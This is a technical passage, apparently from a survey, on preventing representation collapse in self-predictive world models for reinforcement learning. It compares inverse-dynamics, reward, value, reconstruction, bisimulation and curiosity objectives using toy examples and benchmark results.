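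The objective itself does not rule out collapse. Whether training avoids it depends on how fast the predictor learns, the step size and the starting weights, any of which may change with a larger network or new data. The loss is also a poor guide to whether the encoder has collapsed. In the one-weight example, a healthy encoder with w = 1 keeps a loss of 0.19, while the loss of a collapsing encoder approaches zero.

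The theory only partly answers this. Murphy suggests treating training as a game in which the slow target network leads and the fast predictor follows, and thinks existing results on such games might be adapted into a general proof of convergence, which doesn't exist yet. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) models the encoder and its averaged target as a coupled system, but its stability analysis takes the predictor's state as given.

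The better reply is empirical. Tang and colleagues report that adding self-prediction with a stop-gradient clearly improved on the reward-only agent in most of the 30 tasks mentioned above. The added method, BYOL-RL, is the representation-learning part of the exploration method BYOL-Explore. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) trained JEPAs on brain recordings with an averaged target and no term against collapse. An automatic monitor was set to stop a run at any of three warning signs, and none appeared in any reported configuration.

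The same EEG paper, however, cites 2024 work in which an averaged target didn't reliably prevent complete collapse on images. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes a text model whose representations shrank during training and became concentrated in a few dimensions, despite a stop-gradient and an averaged target. The theorems assume linear encoders and an optimal predictor, so these failures don't contradict them, but they show that the guarantee can't be assumed to hold for large networks.

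*GURU* (2026) compares averaged targets with SIGReg in a JEPA used to assess the risk of close approaches between objects in orbit. Training with only an averaged target often collapsed, while training with SIGReg generally did not. The model with the best downstream score used an averaged target, but the paper recommends SIGReg as the more robust method. A team that can monitor its runs and restart the failed ones might reasonably choose the averaged target for its higher score, but a team that can afford only one run could not restart it after a collapse.

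## Making the representation reveal the agent's actions

Spread constraints and stop-gradients can both leave the robot with a representation that varies from image to image but contains only the background. Inverse dynamics adds a requirement that the background can't satisfy. During training, a second network Q receives the representations from before and after an action and has to recover the action:

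inverse loss = mean of ‖Q(z(t), z(t+1)) − a(t)‖²

The recordings already contain the actions, because self-prediction uses them as an input. These actions are also the prediction target here, so the encoder can't change the target to make it easier to predict. Ivashkov and colleagues build on a 2017 method that used features learned this way to compute a curiosity reward.

### The error of a collapsed encoder

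If the encoder is constant, Q receives the same pair of inputs for every transition, so it always predicts the same action. The best constant prediction under squared error is the average action, and its mean squared error is the variance of the actions. In the three-signal example, where the position follows p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + a(t), this variance is 0.19. An inverse loss below 0.19 on new data therefore shows that the encoder hasn't collapsed completely.

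An encoder that keeps only the background does no better, since the background is independent of the actions. But if z = w_p p, Q can solve the equation of motion for the action:

a(t) = (z(t+1) − 0.9 z(t)) / w_p

| Representation | Self-prediction loss | Inverse loss |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| z = b | 0 | 0.19 |
| z = n (noise) | 1 | 0.19 |
| z = p (position) | 0 | 0 |

The inverse loss differs by the full 0.19 between the second and fourth rows, which no spread constraint can distinguish. The loss also penalizes the clock-like state that is independent of the camera input, as long as that state doesn't receive the actions directly.

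Ivashkov and colleagues train their world model on just two terms:

loss = self-prediction loss + λ × inverse loss

Both terms train the encoder, and there is no spread penalty, stop-gradient or target network. The planner later uses only the encoder and the predictor.

### Why the scale can still shrink

The formula for recovering the action works for any nonzero w_p. If w_p = 0.001, for example, Q only has to multiply its inputs by about 1,000. The inverse loss therefore requires the encoder to represent the position, but not at any particular scale.

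This is harmless as long as the predictor makes no errors. But if the wheels slip by 10%, the self-prediction loss is about 0.0019 w_p², while the best inverse loss is about 0.002 at every nonzero scale. Shrinking w_p therefore lowers the total loss until just short of complete collapse. At complete collapse, the inverse loss would jump to 0.19. In practice, Q limits how far w_p can shrink. If Q can multiply by at most 10, the inverse loss rises once w_p falls much below 0.1. Q also has to adapt as fast as the encoder shrinks.

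Boylan and Hokamp saw what looks like this failure in Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to match a target configuration. They trained three models that differed only in their random seed. One reached 68.0% planning success, while the other two collapsed and reached 11.5% and 13.5%. Their explanation is that many sequences of arm commands end in similar positions, so even a good encoder recovers the commands only slightly better than a constant one. Shrinking the representation still lowers the self-prediction loss.

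Their remedy is to turn the recovery of the action into a matching task. For each transition i in a batch of N, Q outputs a guess â_i, and a score compares it with every action in the batch:

score(i, j) = −‖â_i − a_j‖² / (τ d)

Here d is the number of components in an action, and τ is a temperature, set to 0.1, that sharpens the comparison. The loss is the average negative log-probability of picking the action the agent took. As with InfoNCE, a constant encoder can't do better than guessing, so its average loss can't fall below log N.

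With this loss, all three Reacher models worked, scoring 64.0% to 70.5%. Boylan and Hokamp attribute the improvement to the matching task, but the strength of the inverse term may explain part of it. Ivashkov and colleagues kept the plain squared error, gave it a weight of 5 on Reacher, and matched SIGReg on average over five seeds. They also found that a weight of 0.1, the best value for a navigation task, brought performance on Reacher close to random. Their chosen weights ranged from 0.1 to 30 across four tasks. Boylan and Hokamp used one weight for all tasks, which is a practical advantage even if the matching task isn't strictly necessary. The matching task doesn't formally fix the scale of the representation either, because Q can still magnify a small one.

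Prediction errors are also hard to compare when the scale of the representation isn't fixed. On the drawer-and-window task, Boylan and Hokamp report a one-step prediction error of about 0.002 for their model and 0.004 for SIGReg, and suggest that more accurate prediction may partly explain their model's advantage. But the standard deviation of the representation was about 0.24 in their model and 0.99 with SIGReg. The errors are therefore roughly 3.5% and 0.4% of the variance, respectively, so by this measure SIGReg's predictions were more accurate.

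### What the encoder keeps

Ivashkov and colleagues tested what their objective retains in a world where each action moves a single coloured dot some distance across a white canvas. After training on 250,000 transitions, two directions in the 64-dimensional representation carried essentially all the variance, matching the world's two dimensions. The encoder mapped a grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid, and each action shifted the representation by about the same amount wherever the dot was. Without the inverse loss, the encoder mapped every position to the same point.

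They then varied what the agent could control:

| World | Controllable dimensions |
|---|---|
| Two dots, moved independently | 4 |
| Two dots, moved together | 2 |
| One controlled dot, one moving at random | 2 |
| Two independent dots, one coupled pair, one random dot | 6 |

In each world, the number of directions with substantial variance matched the number of controllable dimensions. The randomly moving dot was visible in every image, but the encoder did not represent it. Encoding the dot would have raised the self-prediction loss, because its next position was unpredictable, and would not have helped Q.

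Another test used a triangle that moved and turned. When the rotation was random and the actions controlled only the position, a decoder fitted afterwards drew a round blur in the right place. When the actions also controlled the rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. The images showed the same kind of movement in both cases.

Unlike a random dot, a background that never changes adds nothing to the self-prediction loss, so an encoder with spare dimensions can keep it, though neither this loss nor the inverse-dynamics loss requires it to. Inverse dynamics therefore prevents slow features from crowding out the position, which is their main danger, but does not necessarily remove them.

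### Planning with and without the inverse loss

On OGBench-Cube, where a robot gripper moves a cube in three dimensions, Ivashkov and colleagues' model succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 59% for SIGReg. It roughly matched SIGReg on the simpler TwoRoom, Reacher and Push-T tasks. Training on self-prediction alone did far worse on all four tasks, although the encoder rarely collapsed completely. A linear probe of its representation still explained 83% of the variance in the agent's position in TwoRoom, but only 29% in Push-T.

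The comparison somewhat favours the inverse loss. Ivashkov and colleagues tuned its weight for each task but left SIGReg's at 0.09, and they gave both models one image at a time, while the original LeWM used three on Cube and Push-T. Other groups have since run similar comparisons. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the action from the change in the representation, while Qiao and colleagues keep SIGReg and add an action loss.

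| Source | Method | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boylan and Hokamp | SIGReg | 85.5% | 68.8% | 93.2% | 66.2% |
| | Squared inverse loss | 90.2% | 31.0% | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| | Matching task | 90.7% | 68.3% | 86.7% | 78.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SIGReg (LeWM) | 74.9% | 79.9% | 84.5% | 64.1% |
| | Delta-JEPA | 100.0% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% |
| Qiao and colleagues | SIGReg (LeWM) | 88.4% | 86.4% | 96.0% | 73.2% |
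| | SIGReg + action loss | 92.8% | 82.4% | 95.5% | 69.1% |
| | AVL-JEPA | 93.2% | 85.2% | 96.0% | 78.2% |

SIGReg's results on the same task differ by up to 18 points between groups, so the useful comparisons are mainly those within a group. Within groups, replacing SIGReg with an inverse loss improved performance on Cube by 13 to 25 points, including in experiments that didn't tune the weight for each task. Adding an action loss while keeping SIGReg did not improve performance on Cube. The Gaussian target itself may hurt performance on Cube, but the groups also trained their models differently.

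On the drawer-and-window task, Boylan and Hokamp's plain squared inverse loss reached 75.3%, close to the matching task's 80%, so most of the gain over SIGReg comes from predicting actions at all. This gain was measured on goals only 25 steps away. On the benchmark's official version, which allows up to 750 steps, both SIGReg and the matching task failed in all 250 attempts.

### Decoding the action from the change

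Delta-JEPA gives Q only the difference z(t+1) − z(t). In the three-signal example, this loses a little information. With z = p, the difference is a(t) − 0.1 p(t), and the best estimate of the action from it has an error of 0.0095, compared with zero when Q receives both representations.

Using only the difference between the representations makes one shortcut less effective. Suppose the robot's front wheels are in view and their angle shows the last command. The encoder could then represent only that angle, z(t) = a(t−1). A network that receives both representations can read the action directly from z(t+1), and the predictor, which receives the action as input, also makes no error. Both losses are zero, although the representation contains nothing about the room. If Q receives only the difference, a(t) − a(t−1), its error is 0.095, half the variance of independent actions, so encoding the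 position becomes a much better solution.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason for their design, and their ablation results are consistent with it. Decoding from the difference between the two representations, instead of from both, raised the success rate from 76.5% to 89.1% on Push-T and from 95.9% to 100% on TwoRoom. The gains on Reacher and Cube were about one point or less. They didn't directly test whether the version that decodes from both representations had learned a shortcut.

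The full method recovers five actions from the change over five steps. If the actions were independent movements that added up, the total change would reveal only their sum, and even the best decoder would leave 80% of their variance unexplained. A collapsed encoder would still do worse. The weight of the loss mattered here too. On Push-T, the model nearly collapsed at a weight of zero, still performed poorly at 0.1, and performed best at 50.

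The shortcut is easier when the encoder receives the commands as input. In *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap*, Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles (2026) train a world model of computer-controlled milling machines whose encoder receives both past commands and sensor readings. They note that recovering the commands is then a weaker constraint. Their model also uses a variance and covariance penalty and an averaged target.

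### Combining action prediction with spread constraints

The largest reported effect of inverse dynamics comes from a model that also had spread constraints. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for a two-room task with a randomly placed wall. The loss combines self-prediction, VICReg's variance and covariance penalties, the slowness loss and the inverse loss. Planning success was 97% with the complete loss and 1% without the inverse loss.

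Bouaziz and colleagues call this a collapse of the representation, but the collapse was probably not complete, because the variance and covariance penalties were still in place. Terver and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations and cite the 2022 work on slow features. The wall is such a slow feature, and an encoder can satisfy every other term by representing the wall and not the agent.

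The variance and covariance penalties also contributed about 50 percentage points each, and the slowness loss about 35. The slowness loss was therefore useful once the other terms prevented the collapse it causes on its own. These results seem to conflict with the claim of Ivashkov and colleagues that the inverse loss is enough by itself, but they concern a harder version of the task with a random wall. The planner needs the wall's location, which the agent can't change. The variance penalties may help to preserve that information, though the ablation doesn't test this.

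Qiao and colleagues combine the two kinds of counterweight in stages. AVL-JEPA first trains with self-prediction, SIGReg and an action loss. A second, shorter stage adds slight noise to some of the input images and trains the model to predict the same clean target with or without the noise. The encoder could do this by discarding whatever the noise disturbs, including information about the effects of actions. To prevent that, the second stage keeps the action loss but freezes the network that recovers the actions.

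Freezing the network also addresses the scale problem. Suppose the network learns to recover the action at w_p = 1 and is then frozen. If the encoder halves w_p, the network cannot adjust, so its estimates are half the true actions and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.0475.

The final model was much more robust to disturbed images than LeWM. With strong noise on the camera input, its success rate was 81.5% on Push-T, compared with 15.3% for LeWM, and 88.7% on TwoRoom, compared with 65.7%. With a shift in colour saturation, which didn't occur in training, its success rate on Push-T was 62.0%, compared with 14.0% for LeWM. LeWM never trained on noisy images, so these gains can't be attributed to the action loss alone.

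In a separate test, Qiao and colleagues compared the predicted effects of 12 action sequences with and without image noise, and measured whether the differences between the sequences kept the same order. On Push-T, the rank correlation was 0.81 for LeWM, 0.97 after the first stage and 1.00 after the second. On TwoRoom, the values were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.98. The action loss in the first stage gave most of the improvement on Push-T but almost none on TwoRoom. All the experiments were in simulation.

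### Missing, delayed and invisible actions

Inverse dynamics needs a record of the actions, which most video doesn't have. Some methods infer substitute actions from the video, but Ivashkov and colleagues argue that these protect against collapse less firmly than real ones. The substitution check shows that if training can choose the actions as well as the encoder, a constant action and a constant representation fit each other perfectly. Measurements of the robot's own body may be a better substitute. When Zhang and colleagues trained their Reacher model to recover the change in joint angles instead of the commands, its success rate was 80.5%, close to the 81.3% with commands. Recovering the change in the fingertip's position gave only 64.9%.

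The action must also have a visible effect within the interval that Q receives. Suppose the wheels respond one step late, so that p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + a(t−1). If successive actions are independent, z(t) and z(t+1) contain no information about a(t), so the inverse loss is 0.19 for every encoder and does not prevent collapse. Giving Q the representations two steps apart lowers the best possible error to about 0.085, because the later position includes the effect of a(t), mixed with the effect of the previous action.

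Longer intervals have some theoretical support. Ivashkov and colleagues cite proofs that multi-step inverse models can recover everything in the environment that the agent controls. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, among other conditions, so they don't cover robots that use cameras and move continuously. The same literature also gives examples where a one-step model can't distinguish two states that differ in ways the agent controls.

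Ivashkov and colleagues' encoder also misses velocity, because it receives one image at a time. They suggest giving it a short history of images.

### Things the agent doesn't control

The objective gives the encoder the same incentive to drop the kicked ball as the random dot, because the robot's actions don't move the ball and the next kick is unpredictable. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may discard information a later task needs, but write that they "consider this a feature rather than a bug". Their premise is that perception should serve action, so a representation should preserve the distinctions that matter for what the agent can do.

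This answer is reasonable for a planner that only has to bring controllable things into a desired state, but less convincing when something uncontrollable determines which action is right. For example, a robot that has to stay out of the ball's way needs to know the ball's position because it can't control where the ball goes.

The reply also doesn't cover things that the agent can control but rarely does. In Push-T, most movements don't touch the block, so Q can usually recover the movement from the agent's position alone. Boylan and Hokamp's linear probe explained 51% of the variance in the block's orientation, compared with 79% under SIGReg, and their model was 6.5 points worse at the task. Zhang and colleagues also found the block's location harder to read linearly from Delta-JEPA than from LeWM, but Delta-JEPA planned better, so a weaker probe result doesn't always mean worse planning.

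A clearer case is a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons on a grid. The arm's movement already reveals the action, so Q doesn't need information about which buttons are on. On a four-by-four grid, Boylan and Hokamp's probe could not recover the button states at all from their model, but it explained about 98% of the variance in those states with SIGReg. Both models encoded the arm almost perfectly. Planning success was 34% with the matching task and 50% with SIGReg. On a larger grid, the rates were 26% and 52%. These were exploratory runs with one seed and 50 episodes each, but the probe result fits the planning result.

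The encoder can also make the opposite error and represent something the agent's actions don't affect. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that the policy that collected the data may create misleading correlations. If the robot always turned left when a lamp was on, the encoder could help Q predict the turn by representing the lamp.

### An agent that never acts

The protection against collapse depends on how varied the actions are. In the three-signal example, if the policy scales its random actions so that the position has a standard deviation of s, a constant encoder has an inverse loss of 0.19 s². At s = 0.1, this loss is only 0.0019. At s = 0 it is zero, because Q is always correct when it outputs zero, whatever the encoder does. Ivashkov and colleagues observed that the encoder collapsed in the extreme case, where their triangle moved at random and the agent had no actions.

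Boylan and Hokamp likewise warn that data in which the agent mostly does nothing, or repeats the same few actions, can weaken their matching task. This matters when a stability reward trains the policy, because a policy that stops moving also removes the encoder's protection against collapse. The inverse loss can't correct this by itself because it trains only the networks, not the policy. If a designer also rewarded the policy for a low inverse loss, standing still would earn the maximum reward.

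## Task objectives: reward, value and reconstruction

An inverse loss gives the encoder as little reason to keep the colour of a traffic light as to keep the kicked ball. Rakelly (2022), in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, points out that an agent driving a car needs that colour to obey the light. Rakelly also ran experiments on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. An encoder trained to recover the actions stored the fruit's position imprecisely. Agents that used it learned more slowly and got less reward than agents whose encoder was trained with a contrastive form of self-prediction.

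A task objective adds a prediction target that depends on the agent's task, usually the reward or the value, which is the expected sum of future rewards. Reconstruction uses the observation itself as the target. It isn't specific to one task, but like predicting reward or value, it ties the representation to something outside the encoder.

### What each target requires

For reward prediction, a small network R estimates the reward r(t) from the representation, and training lowers

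reward loss = mean of (R(z(t)) − r(t))²

We consider two reward rules in the three-signal example, which has background b, position p and noise n. Under the first, the reward is the position, r = p. Under the second, the robot receives a reward of 1 when p is above 3 and 0 otherwise. If positions follow a bell curve, p exceeds 3 about once in 740 steps. The table gives the lowest error any network could reach from each representation. When predicting the next observation, the network also receives the action as input.

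| Representation | Frequent reward | Rare reward | Current observation | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 1 | 0.0013 | 3 | 2.81 |
| z = b | 1 | 0.0013 | 2 | 1.81 |
| z = p | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| z = n | 1 | 0.0013 | 2 | 2.81 |

The frequent reward singles out the position, which no spread constraint could do. The rare reward also favours the position, but only by 0.0013. Reconstructing the current observation rules out the constant encoder but makes encoding the noise as useful as encoding the position. Predicting the next observation removes the benefit of encoding noise, but an encoder that can store only one number then does best by storing the background.

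### The "No Unhealthy Representation Collapse" theorem

Reward prediction requires only information about the present reward. In Rakelly's traffic example, the car gets the same immediate reward whatever the colour of the light, so an encoder can satisfy both the reward-prediction and inverse-dynamics objectives while ignoring the light. Adding self-prediction solves this problem. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a JEPA trained without a stop-gradient or target network, using a self-prediction loss plus a loss for predicting some function of the observation, such as the reward.

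They call two observations equivalent if both have the same target value now and would still have equal values after any identical sequence of actions. Their theorem states that non-equivalent observations get different representations if three conditions hold:

- The environment is deterministic, so an observation and an action always lead to the same next observation.
- The predictor is exactly right for every observation and action.
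- The network that predicts the target is exactly right for every observation.

A corridor of five squares with a reward only in square 5 illustrates the proof. Squares 2 and 3 both give no reward, but moving right twice takes a robot from square 3 to the reward and from square 2 only to square 4.

1. Squares 4 and 5 have different rewards. If they had the same representation, R would output the same number for both and be wrong about one of them. Their representations must therefore differ.
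2. Moving right leads from square 3 to square 4 and from square 4 to square 5. If squares 3 and 4 had the same representation, the predictor would output the same next representation for both, which contradicts step 1.
3. The same argument, one move earlier, shows that squares 2 and 3 must differ.

Self-prediction thus extends the distinction made by the reward to earlier states. Yu and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, in which the guarantee covers only differences that appear in the recordings. If the robot never moved right from square 2, the encoder may merge that square with another. More data can add pairs that the encoder must keep apart, but never removes any.

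The theorem doesn't require equivalent observations to share a representation, so the encoder may also keep information about the colour of the wall.

### Nine clusters from a two-valued reward

Yu and colleagues tested this with images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object. The objects keep the same shape and colour throughout an episode, but their positions change at random at every step. The reward is 1 when the image contains exactly four objects and 0 otherwise.

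Although the reward has only two values, the theorem predicts at least nine distinct representations. For example, images with three objects and images with five both give no reward, but adding an object leads to the reward only when there are three.

| What trains the encoder | Resulting representation |
|---|---|
| Self-prediction and reward | Nine clusters, one for each count |
| Reward only | Three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 |
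| Self-prediction only | One cluster |
| Self-prediction and a random 256-number target | Images kept apart, but not by count |

When the target was the reward, a decoder fitted to the representation could not recover shape, colour or position. When the target was a random but fixed linear function of the image, the decoder recovered the position and some of the shape and colour. The choice of target therefore strongly affects what information the encoder keeps.

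The comparison has some weak points. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work for the collapse under self-prediction alone and show no plot of it. The reward-only model failed to converge at the normal learning rate, so they trained it at a much lower one. They also chose the moment in training when the clusters were most compact, and report that the encoder sometimes spread the clusters into large blobs.

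The environment isn't strictly deterministic either, because the positions are random. The self-prediction loss can reach zero only if the encoder discards them. This probably helped produce the clean clusters. In the run with the random target, the encoder encoded the positions, so its self-prediction loss can't have been zero.

### When the losses are small but not zero

Real training never reaches exactly zero, and the theorem gives no bound for small losses. Repeating the proof with errors shows how the guarantee weakens. Suppose the predictor's output is never more than ε from the correct representation, and the predictor enlarges the distance between two inputs by at most a factor L. If two next representations are a distance δ apart, the current ones must be at least

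(δ − 2ε) / L

apart. With δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and L = 1, the guaranteed distance falls by 0.1 per step and reaches zero ten steps from the reward. If the predictor makes no errors but L = 2, the guaranteed distance after ten steps is only about 0.001. The encoder may still keep distant squares well apart, but the theorem no longer requires it.

The average loss can also be small when the encoder has collapsed completely. Under the rare reward in the table, the constant encoder has a self-prediction loss of zero and a reward loss of 0.0013. If the wheels slip by 10%, as in earlier examples, encoding the position with w_p = 1 adds 0.0019 to the self-prediction loss, which is more than it removes from the reward loss. The encoder can reduce this added loss by shrinking w_p, which brings back the problem of scale. The reward signal is also intermittent, since about 71% of training batches would contain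 no reward if each had 256 transitions drawn at random.

Before the robot earns its first reward, a constant encoder makes both losses exactly zero. The theorem still holds, but it does not rule out this collapse because all observations in the data are then equivalent. A robot that stays parked in front of a wall may never earn a reward. Including a task reward in the policy's objective also does not ensure that the agent finds and exploits it, as Metoyer's agents with a reset action showed.

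### Predicting value

A value network estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for each action. Its target depends on later events, so an encoder trained on value has to keep information about distant rewards even without self-prediction. It may still merge different situations that have the same value. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, a reward of 0.9 now has the same value as a reward of 1 at the next step.

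Ni and colleagues prove that value prediction and self-prediction together make separate reward prediction unnecessary. If both are exact, the expected reward follows from

r = Q(z, a) − γ × expected value of the best next action

where Q is the value of taking action a and γ is the discount factor. In their 20 grid-world puzzles with rare rewards, adding self-prediction to value learning clearly improved the agents' returns. It also worked better than training the encoder on reward and self-prediction and keeping it fixed while the agent learned values.

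Value prediction alone has the same weakness under sparse reward. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if rewards are rare, a network able to output only zero immediately gets a low error but can't improve the policy. They found that the rank of the networks' features fell during training in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, most dramatically for one of the three agent types. The rank did not consistently decline in Pong, where points are frequent.

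In one unlucky run on a version of Pong with sparser rewards, the agent solved the game only after its representation recovered from collapse. That is only one run, but across harder Atari games, agents with low feature rank mostly scored less than half the human average. Lyle and colleagues then trained extra outputs to stay close to their initial values, which forces the network to preserve some of its original features. This substantially improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge without any special exploration method, so poor representations probably contributed to the low scores and were not just a result of finding no reward.

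Adding random prediction targets also raised the rank and helped in Montezuma's Revenge. But in complex games with frequent rewards, the extra targets could slow learning, presumably because they interfered with the real ones.

### When zero reward trains the encoder to collapse

Bisimulation learning uses rewards to set distances between representations. Two states should be close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar next states:

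d(i, j) = |r_i − r_j| + c × distance between the next states

Here r_i is the expected reward in state i under the current policy, and c is a number below 1. If the next states are random, the second term compares their distributions, again using d. The encoder learns to place the representations of i and j a distance d(i, j) apart.

When rewards are frequent, this removes distractions effectively. In the three-signal example with r = p, random actions and c = 0.5, the distance is 1.82 |p_i − p_j|. An encoder with z = 1.82 p matches this distance exactly and encodes neither the background nor the noise.

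*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves that no bisimulation distance can exceed the largest difference in expected reward divided by 1 − c. If the agent has found no reward, every target distance is therefore zero. Bisimulation learning then trains the encoder to become constant, whereas ordinary reward prediction only fails to penalize a constant encoder. The pull towards collapse stays strong even after rare rewards appear. With the reward for p above 3, the average target distance is at most 0.0054, compared with 2.05 for r = p.

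"Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning" adds three remedies to an earlier algorithm, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). A limit on the norm of the representation prevents the opposite of collapse, in which distances grow without bound. An intrinsic reward for prediction error creates reward differences where the task provides none. An inverse-dynamics loss preserves information about the agent's actions without relying on rewards. Only the inverse-dynamics loss directly penalizes a constant encoder. The intrinsic reward is computed from prediction errors in the representation, so it disappears if the encoder has already collapsed.

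The experiments support the combination, but they don't isolate collapse:

- In a pole-balancing task where only 1% of the usual range of angles earned a reward, DBC failed because its distances exploded, and limiting the length solved the problem.
- In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every method without the intrinsic reward stayed near zero return. DBC with the intrinsic reward but no length limit was unstable. The two together solved the task, and the inverse loss made learning faster and steadier.
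- In a sparse-reward task learned from images with video playing in the background, DBC made no progress, while the version with the remedies learned the task.

The Mountain Car result is hard to interpret because the intrinsic reward also helps the agent reach the hilltop, so the agent might have needed that reward even with a perfect encoder.

Later work has changed the reward term. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that averaging rewards over actions can hide differences between states. If one state gives +1 or −1 depending on the action and another always gives 0, both may average 0. Comparing state-action pairs separates them, but it can't help when every action gives zero reward.

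*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles the zero-reward case by replacing the true rewards with random samples from a predicted normal distribution whose spread has a lower limit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, two samples differ by about 0.11 on average even if both true rewards are zero, so the target distances no longer vanish. But if the spread is the same everywhere, this adds the same distance to every pair of states, so like a spread constraint, it prevents complete collapse without indicating which differences matter.

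On most of the three robot-arm tasks, their predicted rewards worked better than true ones, even without the exploration bonus that the full method adds. The noise may not be the only reason, because their reward network learns to predict the sum of rewards over several steps, which is zero less often than a single-step reward. Each result also comes from only three random seeds.

### When reward prediction shrinks the features

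Reward prediction can even cause collapse in a method that uses successor features, which separate knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the task. The encoder outputs features φ, and a second network outputs ψ, the expected discounted sum of future features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ · w, then the value is ψ · w, and a new task only requires new weights w.

The standard loss compares predictions at successive steps:

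successor loss = mean of ‖φ(t+1) + γψ(t+1) − ψ(t)‖²

Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that constant features bring the temporal-difference loss for successor features to zero. For example, if γ = 0.9, constant features φ = 1 and successor features ψ = 10 give an error of φ + γψ − ψ = 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. In a two-room grid world, they observed that the successor features of different states became nearly parallel.

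A reward loss, (r − φ · w)², discourages constant features when rewards vary, because constant features can't predict varying rewards. If the reward is nearly always zero, however, training mostly pushes φ · w towards zero, and it can do so by shrinking the features. Suppose φ and w are single numbers that learn at the same rate from rewards of zero. Starting from φ = 1 and w = 2, gradient descent in small steps takes φ to zero and leaves w at about 1.73, at which point the reward prediction is perfect. Chua and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which the reward loss drove the features towards zero in this way.

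They apply a stop-gradient to the features in the reward loss, so that it trains only w. In the one-number example, φ stays at 1 and w falls to zero. Instead, they train the encoder with a value loss, which compares ψ · w with the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. They drop the successor loss.

In a 3D environment with four rooms, agents learned less well without the stop-gradient. This shows that the stop-gradient matters, but not that it prevented the features from vanishing, because the method also scales the features to a fixed length. The remedy also depends on rewards, because if none ever arrive, w shrinks to zero and the value loss provides no gradient for the encoder either.

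### Reconstruction and physical labels

Reconstruction works against collapse even if the agent never finds a reward, because every image provides a target. In the puzzles of Ni and colleagues, where observations were clean grids of 147 numbers, predicting the next observation gave higher returns than self-prediction. When the same group added 16 to 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated walking robots, performance fell much faster with observation prediction than with self-prediction. Agents with neither objective still did worse than those that predicted the observations, including the noise.

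Reconstruction can also neglect small details such as the robot's ball. Chua and colleagues found that successor features with a reconstruction loss captured the layout of a grid world poorly when the agent saw the whole map, where a move changes only a few pixels. They performed better with a first-person view, which changes more at every step.

Some recent world models use measured physical quantities as targets. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) keeps SIGReg to prevent complete collapse and adds a small network that trains the encoder on the positions of important objects, in this case balls. This improved planning and reduced prediction error. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) describes related methods that match distances between representations to distances in the recorded task state, or to the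 value of reaching a goal. For the robot, labels of the ball's position would provide a useful target in every image, even if no reward ever arrived. However, someone has to decide in advance that the ball matters and measure its position.

### What the next task needs

An encoder trained on a reward for position may discard information about the ball. If the next task is to avoid the ball, a new policy or new reward weights can't restore that information. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as "the curse of φ", meaning that the objective that trains the features determines which later rewards a weighted sum of them can represent.

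Rakelly sets a much stricter standard: a representation is sufficient only if it supports the best policy for every possible reward in the environment. One objective that meets this standard maximizes the information that the current representation and action give about the next representation. But it also preserves anything predictable over time, including roadside objects that are irrelevant to driving. Rakelly leaves open whether an objective can discard more and still produce a sufficient representation without knowing the reward.

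Training on the new task can change the encoder, but it may do so slowly. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 30 successive sets of random labels for the same 1,000 handwritten digits. Over time, smaller networks got worse at fitting new sets, while sufficiently large ones got better. A larger network may therefore help a robot that changes tasks often, provided its encoder can still learn from its camera images.

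Discarded information can also matter when the task stays the same. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing apparently irrelevant details could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent hasn't seen. For example, a robot whose reward has never depended on the ball may have learned to ignore it before the first time it rolls under the robot's wheels.

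## Curiosity objectives

A task reward can't help a robot that never finds one. A curiosity objective gives a robot parked in front of a wall a reason to leave. In the most common form, the reward is the error of the predictor P from self-prediction:

curiosity reward = ‖P(z(t), a(t)) − z(t+1)‖²

The curiosity reward is also the self-prediction loss. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to lower it and the policy to raise it. The policy shifts toward states where the predictor still makes errors, the predictor trains on the new data, the error there falls, and the policy shifts elsewhere. An inert policy that keeps facing a blank wall earns zero, the lowest possible reward, because a trained predictor makes no errors there.

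### An active robot with an empty representation

A curiosity reward discourages the inert policy, but it doesn't by itself stop the encoder from collapsing. If the encoder is constant, the error is zero wherever the robot goes, so the curiosity reward is also zero and the policy gets no learning signal.

Before that point, curiosity can speed up the collapse. In the example of the robot on its track, with wheels that slip by 10%, let w be the weight the encoder gives to the position and s the standard deviation of the position under the robot's random actions. The best predictor's error is 0.0019 w²s². The encoder can lower this error by shrinking w, and a curious policy can raise it by increasing s. If both follow the full gradient in small steps at the same rate, w² + s² stays constant. When w and s both start at 1, w falls to zero and s rises to 1.41. Larger movements cause larger errors,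 so by the end w is shrinking twice as fast as it would if s had stayed at 1.

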